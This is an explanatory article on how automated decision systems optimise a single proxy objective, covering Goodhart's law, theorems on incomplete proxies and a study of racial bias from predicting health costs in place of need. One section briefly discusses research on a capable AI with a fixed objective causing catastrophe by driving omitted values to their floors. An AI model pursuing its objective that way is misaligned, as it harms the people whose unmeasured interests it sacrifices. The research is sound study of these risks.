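# Single-objective optimisation in deployed algorithms: cost minimisation, fraud detection and the harms of optimising a proxy

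## How an automated decision system is given its goal

Hospitals, welfare agencies, tax authorities and companies use software to help decide whom to treat, whose claim to check or who sees an advert. Single-objective optimisation means making such decisions by one quantity alone, called the objective, which people build or run the system to maximise or minimise. The objective might be money saved or fraud found. Anything left out of it is called an omitted value and has no weight in the choice, however much people care about it. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives an invented example in which a shirt company picks its textile supplier by lowest cost, and so moves its business to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company's calculation is correct, but working conditions are an omitted value and so do not affect the choice.

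Somebody has to choose the objective of an automated decision system. In *The Means of Prediction*, the economist Kasy (2025) defines artificial intelligence (AI) as automated decision-making that maximises some measurable reward, and points out that a person must type that reward into a computer. In practice, the choice involves several steps, often taken by different people. An imaginary clinic illustrates these steps. It has 100 patients with long-term illnesses and a new programme of home visits by a nurse, which has 10 places and aims to help the sickest patients.

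### From "help the sickest" to ten names

A traditional office might never spell out what "sickest" means. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) draws here on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who held that administrators discover how they rank their values only by choosing between concrete policies, and cannot write the ranking down beforehand. But software has to be given this ranking in advance. If officials do not supply it, the choice may pass to the technologists who build the model, who have no authority to make it in a public agency and may choose whatever is technically convenient.

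The clinic's records also have no column for "sickest". To train a model, the clinic needs a label (or target variable), the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It chooses whether a patient spent ten or more nights in hospital during the following year. Hospital nights are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of something people want but find hard to measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples, including loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness, supervisors' reviews for job performance, and the cost of care for medical need (the subject of a well-known study of American hospital patients). "Proxy" is also commonly used for a model's inputs, whereas a proxy label is what the model predicts. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026), for example, discusses inputs such as frequent changes of address that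 stand in for class or migration status.

Even a familiar label involves a choice. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that lenders must choose how many months of missed payments count as "default". The clinic could likewise have picked five nights or twenty and got a different list. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they make such choices. They mostly started from the data they already had, tried a label, and replaced it if it failed. They weighed its validity (whether it captures the concept they care about) against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it took and whether it would carry over to other places. One suggested predicting whether university applicants would earn a grade average above 3.0, because other teams had done so. Another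 had considered giving an essay-scoring model several targets to improve validity, but dropped the idea because the code became unreliable. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and were too few to show how common these practices are, but their accounts show that a label can be chosen for reasons that have little to do with the aim.

The clinic next supplies old records in which the outcome is already known, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions are as close to those outcomes as possible. Such records may not cover everyone. A lender, for example, knows only whether the people it lent to repaid the money. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) describe this problem, usually called selective labels, in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The clinic avoids it because hospitals record how long every patient stays. The trained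 model gives each of the clinic's 100 current patients a risk score, here a number between 0 and 1 for the chance of a long hospital stay, and the patients are then ranked by score.

To turn the ranking into decisions, the clinic needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. It has ten places and ten patients score above 0.62, so the threshold is 0.62. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) proves that filling the places from the top of the ranking is the best policy in the simplest case, where nobody asks for the service without an invitation. If many people ask unprompted, the best threshold can be lower, because uninvited requests would otherwise take places from people with higher scores.

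A fixed number of places can leave little room for other considerations. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) calculated the threshold favoured by a chosen weighting of missed cases, false alarms and differences between groups, and the threshold that capacity allowed, then applied the stricter of the two. Capacity decided the result in over 80% of the configurations they tested, though the exact figure depends on how tight they made the limits. The clinic's nursing budget likewise set its threshold, regardless of anyone's view of how ill a patient should be to qualify. The budget itself is a choice, though. Narayanan notes that the money spent on data and models could pay for more places, and that under certain conditions a cruder selection with more places does more good.

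Suppose the clinic runs the model on paper for a year before the programme opens, and a doctor then examines all 100 patients.

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which something is wrong, here 20 in 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which something is wrong, here 6 in 10, or 60%. False positives are flagged cases in which nothing is wrong, here the four flagged patients who are not seriously ill. Choosing ten patients at random would find two seriously ill patients on average, so the model finds three times as many as chance would. It still misses 14 of the 20, though even a perfect model would miss ten because there are only ten places. If the clinic found money for 30 places, the threshold would drop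 and the longer list might contain 12 seriously ill patients. That would help twice as many people, but precision would fall to 40%.

None of these figures measures how much harm a mistake does. A false positive wastes a nurse's visit at the clinic, but in fraud scoring it puts an honest claimant under investigation. Even within a single system, the usual measures treat all errors of one type as equally bad. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with two refused loans of similar size, one for education and one for a vacation home.

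The last step is to report how well the model performed. Few clinics can spare a doctor to examine everyone, so this one checks its list against the label. Eight of the ten patients on it spent ten or more nights in hospital, so the annual report gives the model's precision as 80%.

### Measuring badly and leaving things out

The difference between that 80% and the doctor's 60% comes from the proxy. Two of the ten patients had long stays because nobody at home could look after them. Some of the seriously ill patients the model missed had stayed out of hospital because they lived far away or had children to care for. The clinic wants to find illness, but nights in hospital are an imperfect measure of it, and a worse one for some patients than for others. This fault is mismeasurement, and a better label would help correct it.

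Suppose the clinic can measure illness perfectly, so its ten places for home visits go to the ten sickest patients, as intended. A few of them are too ill for the visits to make any difference. Others have relatives who already do most of what the nurse would do, while a somewhat healthier patient who lives alone gets no visits. The people who run the clinic are still unhappy with the list because they also care about who would benefit and who has no other help. The goal left out both, an omission that more accurate data on illness would not correct.

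Laufer and colleagues distinguish omitted values, which they place in the modelling of a problem, from mislabelling, which they place in its measurement. Other writers separate the two less clearly. Mitchell and colleagues use "omitted payoff bias" for cases where a college reduces the purposes of higher education to the future grades of the students it admits. Guerdan and colleagues observe that researchers apply the same phrase both to technical problems with prediction, including measurement error, and to cases where people care about more than the predicted risk. As a rough test, if a complaint would still apply with perfect measurement, something is missing from the objective. Many systems have both faults, and correcting the mismeasurement can make the omission harder to notice because the accuracy figures improve.

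### Where the objective sits

People who argue about "the algorithm's objective" may have different things in mind. At the clinic, the phrase could mean the training loss, the decision rule or the institution's own target.

The training loss is the measure of prediction error that the training procedure minimises. Laufer and colleagues illustrate it with the line of best fit through a scatter of points, where the procedure picks the slope and height that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. The clinic's loss measures how far predicted hospital stays differ from recorded ones and does not take into account who ought to get a nurse.

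The decision rule settles that question. It turns scores into actions, here by filling places from the highest score down until they run out. The clinic could change the rule without changing its model, for instance by holding three places for patients who live alone. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) assign prediction and decision to separate roles. The prediction-modeler wants accuracy and the decision-maker wants whatever benefit the decision brings, and they often work in different departments or even different companies. In their example, a bank's lending decision can depend on the interest rate and the business strategy as well as on the predicted chance of repayment.

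The institution's target lies behind both. The clinic's board might, for example, have promised its funders to cut hospital nights by a tenth. That promise would have influenced the choice of label, and the programme's survival would depend on it, yet it would appear nowhere in the code. European regulators make a related distinction in their guidance on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the guidance treats objectives as internal to a system, whether developers encode them or observers infer them from its behaviour. It separates them from the intended purpose, which covers the setting in which people are to use the system and how they must operate it.

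The clinic's developers could refine the training loss for years and achieve little, because this would not change what the board counts. Kasy goes further and argues that when AI harms people, the cause is usually an objective that suits those who control the system but not everyone else, rather than imperfect optimisation. Autor (2026), an economist who reviewed the book, finds this close to self-evident. Autor thinks the important questions are what a system maximises, on what data and over what choices, and that an informed citizen can ask them without training in computer science.

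It is harder to establish whether a given case fits that description. A health system that predicts cost may be using cost as a poor proxy for medical need, or it may be trying to lower costs. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, uses this example to warn against confusing a bad label with a bad goal. The formal problem looks the same in both cases. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about omissions, arguing that an investigator needs evidence about the people who built the model to tell whether an omission was careless or deliberate.

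A system can serve a single objective without learning anything. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems ranging from fixed rules to advanced AI, and the textbook chapter treats hand-written software rules as a distinct form of automation. The clinic could replace its model with a rule that gives patients two points for every hospital stay last year and one for every regular medicine. This rule has no training data or training loss. But if the manager tries several points schemes and keeps the one that cuts hospital nights the most, the manager is optimising. The software only applies the chosen rule, and it applies it to every patient alike, without allowing for circumstances that nobody considered when writing it.

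### Why institutions like a single number

An objective makes any two options comparable. If two nurses disagree about which of two patients is sicker, scores of 0.71 and 0.64 settle the disagreement. A manager can also compare this year with last year, or one clinic with another, and an auditor can recompute the results. There is also a democratic case for an explicit target, because it gives critics something definite to challenge. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* compares prediction with the older method, in which a committee debates criteria and weights. It finds that the committee can accommodate several values more easily but may leave no clear record of its reasons. In research on housing assistance that the chapter cites, rules made by deliberation often failed to meet their own stated purpose.

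Several data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues applied a strict cut-off to predictive performance but were flexible about validity, meaning whether the label was worth predicting. One would go ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tolerated flaws in validity if the stakes seemed low or the alternative was too much work. The researchers suggest this is probably because performance can be reduced to one figure, while validity takes judgement over several kinds of evidence. Once budgets and careers depend on that figure, people also have a reason to raise it by whatever means work. Goodhart's law describes this problem, stating that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when someone makes it a target.

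## Why pressure on one measure damages what it leaves out

Goodhart's law began as a throwaway joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s several central banks adopted targets for the money supply, relying on its past statistical relationship with the rest of the economy, which then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls, in an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), that the oil shock and other upheavals of those years could explain part of the breakdown, but that it seemed worst for the measures policymakers had picked as targets. In the paper that became *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he told a 1975 conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control.

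At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more officials rely on a number to make social policy decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it tracks. This is worse than a central bank losing a useful statistic, because the bank can look for another one, while under Campbell's law the public service itself deteriorates.

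*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. One insurance company wanted staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayment but seldom about overpayment, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who assessed whether elderly or disabled people could manage their own affairs earned $325 for finding someone incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 cases the county opened and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr does not report how many of those people really were incapacitated, so these figures do not show how much the fees influenced the findings.

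Kerr blames several things, including managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, the fact that some parts of a job are easier to see than others, and hypocrisy. In cases of hypocrisy, the organisation gets the behaviour it wants and only claims to want something else, so better measurement would not help. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the later accounting literature for reducing Kerr's "reward system" to incentive pay, as if measuring and paying for a behaviour were enough to produce it.

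### Why unpaid tasks suffer

Kerr's cases do not explain why rewarding one task can harm another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that this happens because the tasks compete for the same person's time.

One of their models concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the care and attention to detail that go into it, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The builder likes working up to a point, say 40 hours a week, and will work those hours for a flat fee. Careful work is no more tiring than fast work, so the builder is also happy to divide the time however the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, the builder can earn more with no extra effort by moving hours from care to speed, so the builder moves all of them and the owner ends up with a worthless job. The best contract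 therefore has no bonus, even though speed is measurable and the builder responds strongly to money.

This all-or-nothing switch depends on the two kinds of work being perfect substitutes for the builder. In the more general model, how the tasks interact matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss schoolteachers who might earn bonuses for their pupils' scores in basic skills. The case for a bonus is stronger if teaching those skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. If the two compete for the teacher's effort, the bonus should be smaller, and in some cases zero.

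The theory fits some facts about ordinary firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that fast-food franchisees typically kept at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. Other explanations could account for the same pattern, so it supports the theory but does not test it.

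A flat fee works because people do some work even without extra pay for it. Optimisation software has no such tendency. It raises its objective as high as it can, so a value left out of the objective gets only whatever remains.

### When the objective covers only part of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how little may remain of what a measure leaves out. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A machine acts for this person, but its objective is a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. All L attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so once it is used up, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

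Theorem 1 covers the case where this process settles at a final state. In that state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. This argument depends on the shared resource. If an omitted attribute did not compete with anything in the proxy, lowering it would free no resource for raising the proxy.

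Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such an outcome need not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable. They use a website that recommends content to illustrate what can go wrong. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the site starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7.

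| | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 1 | 7 and 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting level | 7 and 7 | 1 and 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 and 7.07 | 0 and 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine does a lot of good. Because of the squares, a small gain in revenue at the start reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. By the third row the ratio has reversed, and the same gain in revenue reduces diversity by seven times as much. The final step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers utility by about 12%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the result was eventually worse than their starting point.

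The floor of 0 limits the damage here to just under two points of utility. Theorem 2 shows that with lower floors, the damage can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will leave the person below that level if the floor of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity. Loosely speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.

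The proof resembles the first one. Among all the states that are possible and good enough, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. From there the machine can lower an omitted attribute a little more and spend what it saves on the proxy. The new state has a higher score, so it cannot be one of the good ones, and the machine's search for the highest score must therefore end outside them. Only a floor could block that last move. (The website example cannot show this, because squares grow again below 0, and lowering an attribute further would use up the resource instead of freeing it.)

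The condition can fail. For example, if two attributes must add up to no more than 16 and a unit of either is always worth the same, a machine could trade one for the other forever without changing the total value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns or rising costs, with some technical conditions, are enough to rule this out. That makes the condition fairly plausible for public services, where the tenth fraud inspection of the same household surely achieves less than the first. The theorem cannot establish whether the floors are low enough.

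### Four ways a proxy can fail

Every failure in this model comes from leaving something out, because the machine measures revenue and engagement perfectly. Real proxies also contain errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. All four could occur in the imaginary clinic from the previous section, which uses nights in hospital as a proxy for illness.

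*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when selecting for high scores on a measure selects for noise as well as the goal. Patients with very long stays tend to be sicker than average, but they are also more likely to have stayed for some unrelated reason. If illness and hospital nights both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8 (where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), patients with extreme stays will on average be only 80% as extreme in their illness. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but the patients with the longest stays are still the clinic's best guess at who is sickest. *Embedded Agency (2019)* suggests that this is the easiest variant to correct for, since Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, shows how much to discount a high score.

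*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its range. At the clinic, a patient who spends 300 nights in hospital may be waiting for a care home place. Discounting the score by a fixed percentage would not help much, because the score's meaning changes suddenly and the clinic has few such cases to learn from.

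*Causal Goodhart* comes from acting to change a measure, rather than using it to choose between cases. If the clinic's board has promised to cut hospital nights by a tenth and the hospital sends everybody home early, the count falls but nobody is healthier. This can happen even if the clinic perfectly understood the original relationship between hospital nights and health.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, other people respond to the measure to serve their own goals. Local doctors who discover that long stays raise a patient's score might keep patients in hospital longer to get them a nurse. In the best-known story of this kind, the authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider adversarial Goodhart the closest of the four variants to Campbell's law. They also point out that the variants often occur together,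 so a clinic might have trouble telling which one has distorted its figures.

### How much selection is too much

Regressional Goodhart seems harmless in the clinic partly because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied what happens under other distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the measure as the goal plus an error, keep only the cases with the highest measured scores, and progressively tighten the selection. In their main results, the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, which is the source of the last row here.

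| Goal | Error | Average goal among the selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Anywhere between 0 and 1 | Exponential: extreme errors are uncommon | Rises, then levels off |
| Anywhere between 0 and 1 | Power law: extreme errors are fairly common | Rises, then falls back to the average of all cases |
| Exponential | Power law, with the largest errors where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum |

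Over-optimising is thus harmless in the first row, useless in the second and harmful in the other two. In the third row, for example, if the goal can never exceed 1 and a case scores 50, nearly all of that score must be error, so the score gives almost no information about the goal. When both the goal and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which of them produces extremes more often. If the goal does, even the highest scores are trustworthy.

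From this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive limits on how selectively a measure can be used. When the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extremes are fairly common, they suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should not be used to select fewer than the top 49% of cases. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, the clinic that picks ten patients out of 100 would need a correlation of about 0.995, which a real health record is unlikely to provide.

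Those figures mark roughly the point where stricter selection stops helping, and they do not apply to normally distributed errors. Even in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's heavy-tailed examples, where the goal also follows a power law, that point comes only at a far stricter level of selection. Past it, selecting by the measure is still no worse on average than selecting at random, as long as the error is independent of the goal. This is because a case with a higher goal value is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as one with a lower value.

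Selecting on a proxy therefore does worse than chance only if the proxy's errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the most extreme errors occur where the goal is lowest, and stricter selection lowers the average goal without limit. But Majka and El-Mhamdi find that if goal and error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising however the two are related. In their heavy-tailed example, the goal ends at its minimum because large errors go with low goal values. In a fraud office, this would correspond to a score that makes its largest errors on honest people with complicated lives. Only data from real systems can settle how common such errors are in practice, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of this.

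One possible source of such errors is an algorithm that changes the people it is applied to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommendation algorithm has already shown, and a designer who underestimates this drift. They compared 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which is a simple formula with no machine learning. The designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a small model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with the goal before launch and still be a poor guide afterwards.

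### Do real agencies push hard enough for this to matter?

Most of these results concern optimisation taken to its limit. A benefits office with a dozen investigators and an annual budget optimises only weakly, and only for a few years before a new minister changes the target. Perhaps a rough proxy is good enough under those conditions.

The theory gives this objection considerable support. In the website example, every change the machine makes between the first row and the second is an improvement, and an organisation that stopped anywhere before the third would still be better off than when it started. A badly run organisation has even more to gain. If the site had started with values of 2, 2, 4 and 4, much of the resource would have been unused and its utility would have been 12. Even complete optimisation of the proxy would then have raised utility to 14.1. More generally, Zhuang and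 Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 3 that limited optimisation of a suitable proxy raises utility near the starting point.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about superintelligent AI. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. The danger comes from the system's competence, and limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. The proof does not apply directly to a welfare agency, but the argument has the same structure.

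Theorem 3 has its own conditions, however. The proxy must contain the attributes that matter most at the outset, meaning those where a small increase adds the most utility for the resource it uses. If the website's designers had started from the same place but chosen diversity and well-being as their proxy, utility would have fallen from the first step. Yet the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed mostly began with whatever data they had, which does not ensure that a proxy meets this condition. The optimiser must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted values only where doing so improves the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without this assumption, no amount of optimisation is guaranteed to be safe. An office that put thousands of people through investigations to recover trivial sums would not be efficient in this sense, even though it would be optimising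 very weakly.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and they therefore want a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. In the website example, the proxy rises without a pause from 2 to 14.1, with no change at 10, where utility peaks. Weak pressure has the same problem if it continues in the same direction. An agency that raises its savings target by a few per cent every year may eventually go as far as one that optimised hard from the start.

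Unlike Maier and colleagues' AI developers, an agency can usually change course, for instance by updating its objective as conditions change, but it needs some way to notice that it should. In the website example, only diversity and community well-being would show the damage, and the proxy leaves both out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe revenue as straightforward to measure, diversity as costly, and community well-being as extremely challenging. The values that would reveal the damage are often missing from the objective because they were too difficult or expensive to measure.

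## Predicting cost in place of medical need

Outsiders can seldom check what a proxy leaves out, because companies keep their models private and the missing quantity may not appear in any record. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) were able to check in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Through a large academic hospital in the United States, they obtained a commercial model's risk scores for the hospital's patients, the inputs and label behind those scores, and the patients' bills and medical records.

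The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Predicting benefit is hard because it means estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers use future cost as a proxy for need. The study tests whether cost is a good proxy for need, on the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

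### Equal scores, unequal illness

The sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. Each year the model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

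The researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's decision to record a diagnosis, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

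The programme might have improved its members' health and so distorted these comparisons. Guerdan and colleagues list such "intervention effects" among the known difficulties with predictive models. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

The researchers then simulated a list without the gap in health between Black and White patients, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Newspapers and later papers often repeat the second figure, but it does not forecast what a better model would do, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, data that no model could have in advance. The swaps also brought in no sick White patients from below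 the threshold.

Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but a larger share of the original list, so an auditor who compared only these shares would have found no sign of a disadvantage. The disadvantage appears only when the auditor also considers how ill the patients were.

### Why the model looked accurate

The model was well calibrated across Black and White patients, which made it fair by the usual test. Patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, whichever group they were in. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059.

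Costs understated the medical needs of Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. If two patients each have four chronic conditions but one has a bill $1,801 lower, a model that predicts both bills correctly gives that patient a lower score. That patient would have to be sicker to reach the same score, and so to reach the threshold. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because the spending gap is real and an accurate model reproduces it. Leaving race out of the inputs does not help either, because a patient's past claims already reflect how much care that patient received.

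Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses (1.9 active conditions against 1.2). Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost less. This gap shrinks to $1,144 a year when the patients also have the same particular illnesses.

All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain why they received different amounts of care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as distance, transport, and demands from jobs or children, and to how doctors and patients interact. They cite a trial in Oakland, California, in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. In the hospital's data, Black patients also had lower bills for surgery and specialists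 and higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit with delayed care.

Each of these obstacles also affects patients who are not Black. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that poorer, rural and less-educated patients lose out in the same way. The mechanism makes this a reasonable inference, but the 2019 study measured only the difference between Black and White patients.

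In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this problem *label choice bias*, a mismatch between what a model should predict and the biased proxy it actually predicts. Routine checks miss it because they compare the model's predictions with that same proxy. To detect it, someone has to state what the model is for and test the predictions against that purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with dozens of organisations and found label choice bias far more often than models that had the right target but were inaccurate for some groups. Those organisations had agreed to be examined, so they may not be typical.

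Systems that do not learn from data can also have this fault. Nearly every American emergency department ranks arriving patients by the Emergency Severity Index, a set of rules that combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with an estimate of the resources each patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance as well as with urgency. At one academic medical centre, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and researchers found that the index was much better at identifying these conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

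### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested whether the choice of label caused the bias. They trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same training method, left out race and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another "avoidable" cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

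| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The group was the same size but had 41% more illness, and its share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance notably similar. That is a little generous, since the illness model captured about a quarter less of the costs than the cost model did, but this loss matters little for a programme meant to help sick people.

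The 3% of patients that the total-cost model selected had 10.5% of the chronic conditions, compared with about 3% for a random selection of the same size. In terms of Goodhart's law, cost is a proxy whose errors are not bad enough to make selection worse than chance. A hospital that replaced a lottery with this model would help many more sick people, but it would still pass over some who were sicker than those it selected. The model's improvement over chance may be one reason nobody found the problem earlier.

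Better cost predictions might also make the racial disparity worse. The commercial model, trained on national data, selected a top group that was 17.7% Black. The researchers' own cost model, fitted to this hospital's patients, selected a group that was 14.1% Black. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What the doctors changed

Enrolment depended on doctors and administrative rules as well as the model. Doctors saw extra information about patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether the programme would suit them. In the sample, 1.3% of observations ended in enrolment, and 19.2% of those were for Black patients.

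To measure the doctors' contribution, the researchers simulated enrolment without them, keeping the number of people enrolled at each percentile of the score but choosing those people at random. Black patients made up 18.3% of this simulated group. The doctors had therefore raised the Black share by less than one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. When the researchers instead selected the patients with the most predicted illness at each percentile, the Black share was 26.9%.

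The same simulations suggest that the doctors did not choose especially sick patients of any race. The patients enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 3.4%, and choosing by predicted illness would have given 6.4%.

The doctors may have had good reasons that the data do not record. For example, some patients were ineligible because they lived in a nursing home or had changed insurance, and a doctor might sensibly prefer a patient who was likely to benefit over one who was sicker. But the doctors considered only patients whom the score had already selected, and they corrected very little of its bias even though they could see patients' records and were free to depart from the ranking.

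### Was the hospital trying to save money?

The study did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of the insurance group UnitedHealth, sells to hospitals. UnitedHealth defended the model, saying the researchers had confirmed that it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The company added that the wider product uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care for doctors to address.

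This defence has some merit. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also points out that some developers predict cost in order to reduce spending. The hospital had reason to reduce spending as well as to find the sickest patients, because its contracts for these patients made it bear some of the financial risk of their care, and the programme existed partly to reduce costs. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice of label reasonable for these reasons.

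Predicting cost was also common practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used models of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools. Cost is also convenient to use. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that many datasets include it and it needs no cleaning. But if the industry judges models by how accurately they predict cost, a vendor that switches to predicting illness will score worse, even if its patient lists become much better.

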